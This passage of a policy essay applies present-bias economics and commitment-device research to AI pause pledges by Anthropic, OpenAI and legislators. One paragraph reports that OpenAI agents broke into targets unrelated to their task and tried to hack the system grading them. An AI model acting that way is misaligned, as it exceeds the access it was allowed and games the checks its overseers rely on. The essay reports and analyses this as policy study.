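The gap between 14 days and 60 might look like a failure of resolve, but a company with no present bias could make the same choice. Suppose each day of waiting brings a safety benefit worth 28 in arbitrary units. If competitors don't wait, the company's competitive loss rises with the square of the number of days, d, because a longer wait gives them more chance to overtake it. The net benefit is

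28d − d²

If a company waits d days alone, its net benefit is 28d − d², which is greatest when d is 14. If a law makes every company wait, none falls behind the others, so the loss, d², might be only a fifth as large. The net benefit is then 28d − d²/5, which is greatest when d is 70. The same company, with the same values and no present bias, would therefore wait 14 days alone but support a 70-day wait for everyone.

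Present bias could also produce a 14-day wait. A company with a β of 0.5 would count a delayed safety benefit of 28 for each day it waits as 14. If its immediate competitive loss from waiting d days were d²/2 instead of d², it would maximise 14d − d²/2 by again waiting 14 days. An observer would need to know how much the company expected to lose by waiting to infer its β.

In practice, the difference between acting alone and acting together may be larger than in this example, because the safety benefit also depends on competitors. If they keep developing new models, one company's wait does little to slow the field. Parekh reports Amodei's view that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days after each new model could soon lose its lead.

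Häggström, a critic of the race to build advanced AI, rejects this reasoning. He calculates that if the technology were six generations away from escaping human control, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that by only 84 days, and only if the company made no other progress while it waited. In his view, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

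Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. If he is right, Anthropic could do harm by waiting longer on its own, but if Häggström is right about the danger, a 14-day wait is far too short. Neither argument depends on whether Anthropic is present-biased.

Mowshowitz, another critic, had concluded from Anthropic's October share filing that the company would do nothing on its own to slow down except admit outside evaluators. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its competitors unless AI helped build better AI. Anthropic's steps in November went further than he had predicted. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written later, still calls the safety practices that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company's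 strategy encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well.

### Delays that developers chose

Anthropic has also delayed work when its policy did not clearly require it to. It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next system from November 2026 until at least January 2027. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

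The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. According to Parekh, it was moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to making them safer, in addition to dozens it had already moved. A strongly present-biased company should be reluctant to make such immediate sacrifices for a later benefit.

The delay may have been a smaller sacrifice than it looked. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. A single day's movement can have many causes, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. The company may also gain customers and recruits by appearing careful.

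OpenAI has also reported pausing training after its agents' break-ins in July 2026. Amodei describes how the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. If OpenAI's existing safety rules required the pause, then a pause commitment worked. If managers decided on it after the break-ins, it shows that they will respond to a danger they have just seen. Responding to a forecast of danger is harder because the benefit of stopping is less obvious.

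Anthropic's delay raises a similar problem. It doesn't test whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, because nobody outside the company had a written condition in advance for when pretraining should stop. The next decision will be slightly more informative, because Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. However, the company itself will decide what counts as satisfactory.

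### Were the promises naive?

Nobody appears to have measured β or β̂ among the people who run AI companies or write AI laws. The best available evidence is what they predicted when they made their promises, how they reacted when the promises became hard to keep, and what they promised next.

In 2023, Anthropic expected the requirements for ASL-3 to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards 20 months later and afterwards judged that they had been feasible at a reasonable cost. Anthropic had therefore not underestimated the difficulty of this step, and it kept its promise without needing to pause.

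The company also set a target in February 2026 that its own staff and tools would match outside volunteers at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, almost three months early. The company forecast this research project well, but that doesn't show it can predict whether it would give up a commercial lead.

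The forecasts for higher safety levels were less accurate. Anthropic explained in 2026 that it had always recognised it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone, and had hoped governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. On this account, it was too optimistic about governments, not about its own resolve. But it wrote this after changing its mind, and people can misremember what they once expected. Anthropic did warn in its 2023 policy that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, which supports part of the account.

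Present bias also does not easily explain the timing of the change. In the simplest β model, people reverse a plan when its cost becomes immediate. Anthropic dropped its promise before it had to pause, when both the cost and the benefit of a pause were still in the future and β would have reduced them by the same proportion. A company might do this because it had learned something new, or because it had realized that it would not keep the promise, like the sophisticated savers in John's model who decline a contract because they know they would not stick to it.

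However, the pledge may have been close to taking effect. Two weeks earlier, the company had reported that it was struggling to rule out that one of its thresholds had been crossed. A promise to pause can also be a burden before it takes effect, if investors or customers worry about a halt. So the timing weakens the case for present bias but doesn't disprove it.

Anthropic has said it was surprised by ambiguous tests and slow governments, but not that it misjudged its own willingness to stop. This doesn't rule out naivete, because naive people might also blame circumstances. Anthropic's next policy had a weaker obligation and more explicit exceptions. Of the explanations for weak rules in the previous section, justified flexibility fits this change best, but a company that had been naive and learned from it might also have abandoned the promise.

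Amodei's November essay contains one clear prediction of future resolve. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Someone with a β̂ of 1 would see no need to add a penalty to that statement, and Amodei adds none. But someone with good reason to trust themselves could write the same sentence, as could someone who wanted to reassure the public.

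In September 2026, Amodei argued that pausing AI would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that extra time had since become very valuable. His company's formal promise, however, was strongest when a pause was a distant possibility and weaker by the time he thought slowing down was urgent. Present bias would produce this pattern, but so would closer competition, and the public record is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

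## How to set the strength of a pause when forecasts of resolve are unreliable

Anyone drafting an AI pause must choose its strength without knowing how much reluctance it will have to overcome. Research on saving and exercise suggests several ways to make commitments work for people who misjudge their own resolve, though each works less well for a pause.

### Minimum penalties

One solution is to rule out weak commitments. For example, a government could require developers that pledge to pause to accept a minimum penalty for breaking the pledge. In John's model, a minimum penalty helps partially naive savers only if it deters them from committing or is large enough to make them save.

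In the earlier savings example, a person with a β of 0.6 and a β̂ of 0.8 chooses a penalty of 0.052 but needs one of 0.164. A shock wipes out their income in 40 percent of periods, so they refuse any penalty above 0.09. The table compares this person with another whose shocks are half as common and whose item is worth 1.575 instead of 1.6. The second person chooses and needs the same penalties as the first, but will accept up to 0.24 because a shock is less likely to make them pay. The results assume no shock in the first period.

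| Minimum penalty | Shocks in 40% of periods | Shocks in 20% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts, defaults, loses 0.052 | Accepts, defaults, loses 0.052 |
| 0.08 | Accepts, defaults, loses 0.08 | Accepts, defaults, loses 0.08 |
| 0.12 | Declines | Accepts, defaults, loses 0.12 |
| 0.17 | Declines | Accepts and saves |
| 0.25 | Declines | Declines |

A minimum of 0.12 protects the first person and harms the second. No minimum can make the first person save, because they would refuse any penalty large enough to work.

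In the earlier example, the planner of the AI pause sets an exit cost of 6 when 35 is needed. With a required minimum of 20, the pause would still fail, and the total loss would rise from 16 to 30. A compromise by lawmakers between a weak minimum and a strong one could therefore be worse than either.

If pledges are voluntary, a high minimum may stop developers from making them. John warns that offering only high penalties would deter both people who need them without realising it and people who need only small ones. John also doubts that governments should usually make commitments compulsory, because a government would have to know a lot about what each person wants. This objection is weaker for AI, since a dangerous system could harm people other than its developer. But a legislature may also misjudge the minimum for its own pause, unless a constitution or treaty sets it instead.

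### Penalties that don't rely on self-knowledge

Liu and colleagues calculate how large a penalty for early withdrawal must be to protect retirement savings. Suppose a saver plans to spend some money early in retirement and the rest later, and an extra dollar would be equally useful at either time. Once retired, the saver compares what is left of a dollar after the penalty with β times a dollar later. They leave the money alone only if the penalty is at least 1 − β.

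A saver with a β of 0.55 needs a penalty of at least 45 percent to deter them from withdrawing money. If their β̂ is 0.84, they think 16 percent is enough. With a penalty between 16 and 45 percent, they believe their savings are safe, take no other precautions and later withdraw some of the money.

Raising the penalty within this range may discourage withdrawals, but it also makes each one more expensive. Under certain assumptions about preferences, Liu and colleagues find that as the penalty rises, the saver becomes worse off at first and then better off. At 45 percent or more, nobody withdraws early, so nobody pays the penalty.

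A very high penalty does no harm in this model because savers never have an emergency. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2023) allows for unpredictable needs. In its model, the government decides how much each household must put into various accounts, sets the withdrawal penalties and shares the proceeds equally among households.

If everyone has the same β, a single account with a penalty of about 1 − β works nearly as well as the best possible system. If β varies and the government can't tell who has which value, combining an account that people can use freely with one that stays locked until retirement works nearly as well as the best possible system. The locked account greatly helps people with a strong present bias and does the others little harm. Adding a third account with a penalty of about 13 percent helps only slightly more.

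Beshears and colleagues assume that households are fully naive, but partially naive households would behave the same way. The government makes all the advance decisions, so it doesn't matter what people predict about themselves.

By analogy, lawmakers who are unsure how present-biased a developer is might do better to ban a few very dangerous activities and allow the rest than to put a moderate fine on everything. For example, they could prohibit training above a certain scale without outside approval but leave work on existing systems unrestricted.

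The analogy is limited because the government in the model has no present bias and never reconsiders its rules. Savers also get their money back on a known date, whereas a developer that loses its lead during a ban may never regain it.

### Forecasts from past records

Lawmakers need some estimate of β to set a penalty, and asking people about their intentions is a poor way to get one. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2001 survey at a large US employer, where 68 percent of employees thought they were saving too little. While 24 percent of employees planned to save more soon, only 3 percent did, so a forecast based on their plans would have been eight times too high.

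The equivalent record for a pause is whether decision-makers kept similar rules when they became inconvenient. Suppose breaking any of these rules causes a delayed harm of 100, and the past rules had an exit cost of 6. If decision-makers abandoned one rule when the gain from doing so was 90, their β must be below 0.84. If they kept another when the gain was 50, their β must be at least 0.44. A new pause that they would gain 90 by abandoning would then need an exit cost between 6 and 46, and a cautious planner would choose 46. More cases would narrow the range.

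This method also allows for mistakes unrelated to present bias, such as underestimating how tempting the gain will be. But it only works if decision-makers abandoned the earlier rules without good reason. A rule they lifted because the danger had passed is not evidence about β.

A fair measure of how often Congress keeps its commitments would count every comparable rule it adopted in a given period, including those that attracted no attention because lawmakers kept them. The Medicare formula and the pay-as-you-go act look discouraging, but they are only two cases. Even a full count would be a limited guide to an AI pause, because few of the rules would have involved stakes as high or rivals who might overtake anyone who complied.

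Outsiders may forecast resolve more accurately than those who would have to pause, since people in Fedyk's experiments predicted others' behaviour better than their own. A realistic forecast may also reduce support for a pause, as it reduced demand for gym commitment contracts in Carrera and colleagues' study.

### Agreeing now to steps that start later

People may accept a commitment more readily if it doesn't start straight away. In *Save More Tomorrow*, Thaler and Benartzi (2001) proposed that employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises for retirement. The 2004 version reports that 78 percent of those offered the plan at the first employer joined, and 80 percent of those who joined were still in it at their fourth pay rise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent over 40 months.

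The plan suits people who don't foresee their bias, because they don't have to choose a penalty. When they sign up, the sacrifice and the benefit are both in the future, so β reduces both by the same factor. Their take-home pay doesn't have to fall, since the extra savings come out of pay rises. Once they join, they stay in the plan unless they opt out, and people who put off saving may also put off opting out.

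Delaying the start of a commitment makes people more willing to adopt it but doesn't make it harder to abandon. When the start date arrives, the gain from escaping is immediate again, so the pause in the earlier example would still need an exit cost of 35. The delay also gives people time to cancel.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines US workplace savings plans, including some that raise employees' saving rates automatically unless they opt out. Only 40 percent of the employees covered by these increases received the first one on schedule, and more opted out later. The paper estimates that automatic increases raise long-run saving by only 0.3 percent of income, partly because many people withdraw their savings when they change jobs. These employees had not actively chosen the increases, as those who joined Save More Tomorrow had, and this may explain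 some of the difference between the two sets of results.

Lawmakers could apply the same idea to AI by passing a limit on computing power that starts next year and tightens automatically. If the limit applied only to growth, developers would forgo an increase, like employees who save part of a pay rise, instead of giving up computing power they already had. But developers may have borrowed and invested expecting to keep growing.

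The larger difference is how much people gain by leaving. An employee gains little by leaving a savings plan today instead of next month, so leaving is easy to put off. A developer could gain a great deal by escaping a limit, and could pay people to work full-time on finding a way out. The Medicare cuts were automatic too, but Congress passed 17 laws to stop them. A small first step that took effect immediately would give lawmakers some evidence about whether the larger steps were likely to survive.

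### A steady price instead of an all-or-nothing rule

Carrera and colleagues used their estimates of β and the health benefits of exercise to calculate how their $80 attendance contracts affected the gym members who accepted them. On average, these members lost the equivalent of $7.91 with a target of 8 visits, $18.69 with 12 and $10.51 with 16.

Some of this loss was money that members forfeited and someone else could use, so the contracts could still benefit society as a whole, and the 12-visit contract did so slightly. It raised attendance by an estimated average of 1.22 visits across everyone offered it. Paying all members $1.90 per visit would have raised attendance by the same amount, with greater health benefits and less trouble for the members. Carrera and colleagues put the net social gain from this payment at $4.39 per member.

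The payment does better partly because it spreads the extra visits among more people. The contract affects only those who accept it, and to make many extra visits they have to go on days when it is very inconvenient. The payment also gives people the same incentive every day, whereas members with a contract can put off visits and then rush to reach the target. Carrera and colleagues found that the 12-visit contract had its largest effect near the end of the four weeks.

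The ideal payment also doesn't depend on what members predict about themselves. A member goes to the gym if the trouble of going is less than β(b + p), where b is the later health benefit and p is a payment received later. Judged by their long-term plans, members should go whenever the trouble is less than b. A payment of (1 − β)b ÷ β makes these two thresholds equal. With a β of 0.55 and a benefit of $9.66, the payment is about $7.90. Carrera and colleagues, who allowed for differences between members, calculated $7.54.

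These estimates come from one gym. Carrera and colleagues did not compare the payment with the best possible contract, and they stress that other contracts might do better.

A charge on continued scaling, such as a fee for each unit of computing power above a limit, would share some of these advantages. It would cover every developer in the country, not just volunteers, and would still have some effect if it were set too low.

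Suppose that using x units above the limit brings a developer an immediate gain of 12x − x² and causes a delayed harm of 10x. If both count in full, the best choice is 1 unit. A developer with a β of 0.55 would choose 3.25. An immediate charge of 4.5 per unit would reduce that choice to 1, but a planner with a β̂ of 0.84 would charge only 1.6, and the developer would choose 2.45. The lower charge would still achieve about 36 percent of the intended reduction.

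This works only if the harm grows gradually, as it does with missed gym visits. If any scaling above 2 units caused a disaster, a charge that reduced a developer's scaling from 3.25 to 2.45 units would not prevent it.

The harm is also much harder to price. People who skip the gym mainly harm themselves, and researchers can estimate the health benefit they lose, whereas most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people, and its size is unknown. A rich developer might simply pay the charge, while foreign competitors would not have to. Developers could also avoid some of the charge by finding ways to build more capable systems with the same computing power.

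### When a pause is too strong

All of these corrections could make a pause too strong, which would do harm if the danger turned out not to be real. In the example with a gain of 90, a harm of 100 and an exit cost of 35, keeping the pause avoids a net loss of 10 if the danger is real. If it isn't, decision-makers will rightly lift the pause and lose 35. The table shows how likely a false alarm can be before no pause would be better, assuming that the exit cost is a real loss and not a payment to someone else.

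| Type of pause | Loss from a false alarm | Highest acceptable chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can lift it | 90 | 10% |
| Exit cost of 35 | 35 | 22% |
| Exit cost of 35, reduced to 5 if an independent body confirms the false alarm | 5 | 67% |

The acceptable chances are low because the decision is close even when the danger is real. If the harm were 1,000, a decision-maker with a β of 0.55 would count it as 550 and keep the pause without any exit cost, at least if they could not put off the decision week by week. A heavy exit cost is therefore most useful in close cases, where a false alarm is also most likely to make the pause a mistake.

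An exception for false alarms makes a strong pause much safer if developers can't abuse it. A bank that waives a penalty after a death in the family, as John's did, can verify the death. Evidence that an AI system is safe is harder to judge, and the developer holds most of it.

A fixed end date also limits the loss from a false alarm. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would end without anyone having to decide that the danger was not real. But it could also end while the danger remained, unless the government extended it.

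A stronger proposal may also never become law. Suppose lifting the pause would certainly cause a harm of 100, but would bring a gain of anywhere from 50 to 100, with every amount equally likely. A decision-maker with a β of 0.55 would keep the pause without an exit cost if the gain were 55 or less. An exit cost of 6 raises this limit to 61, and one of 35 raises it to 90. If the exit cost is a fine that the government can spend, the weaker proposal is worth about 5 on average and the stronger one about 19. Lawmakers who could be sure of passing the weaker proposal should therefore hold out for the stronger one only if it has at least a 26 percent chance of passing.

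If the exit cost is a real loss, the weaker version is worth only 0.36 and the stronger one about 12, so even a 3 percent chance of passing the stronger one would be enough to justify trying for it. In practice, a weak law might serve as a basis for a stronger one, or it might instead convince people that lawmakers had already dealt with the problem.

Some proposals fail because lawmakers never get round to them. Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that once required new staff to decide by a deadline how much to save for retirement, and later let new hires sign up whenever they liked. After three months, participation was 28 percentage points higher among staff who had faced the deadline. Staff without a deadline took two and a half years to reach that level. Requiring a legislature to vote on a pause by a fixed date might work the same way, but only if most of its members already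 wanted one.
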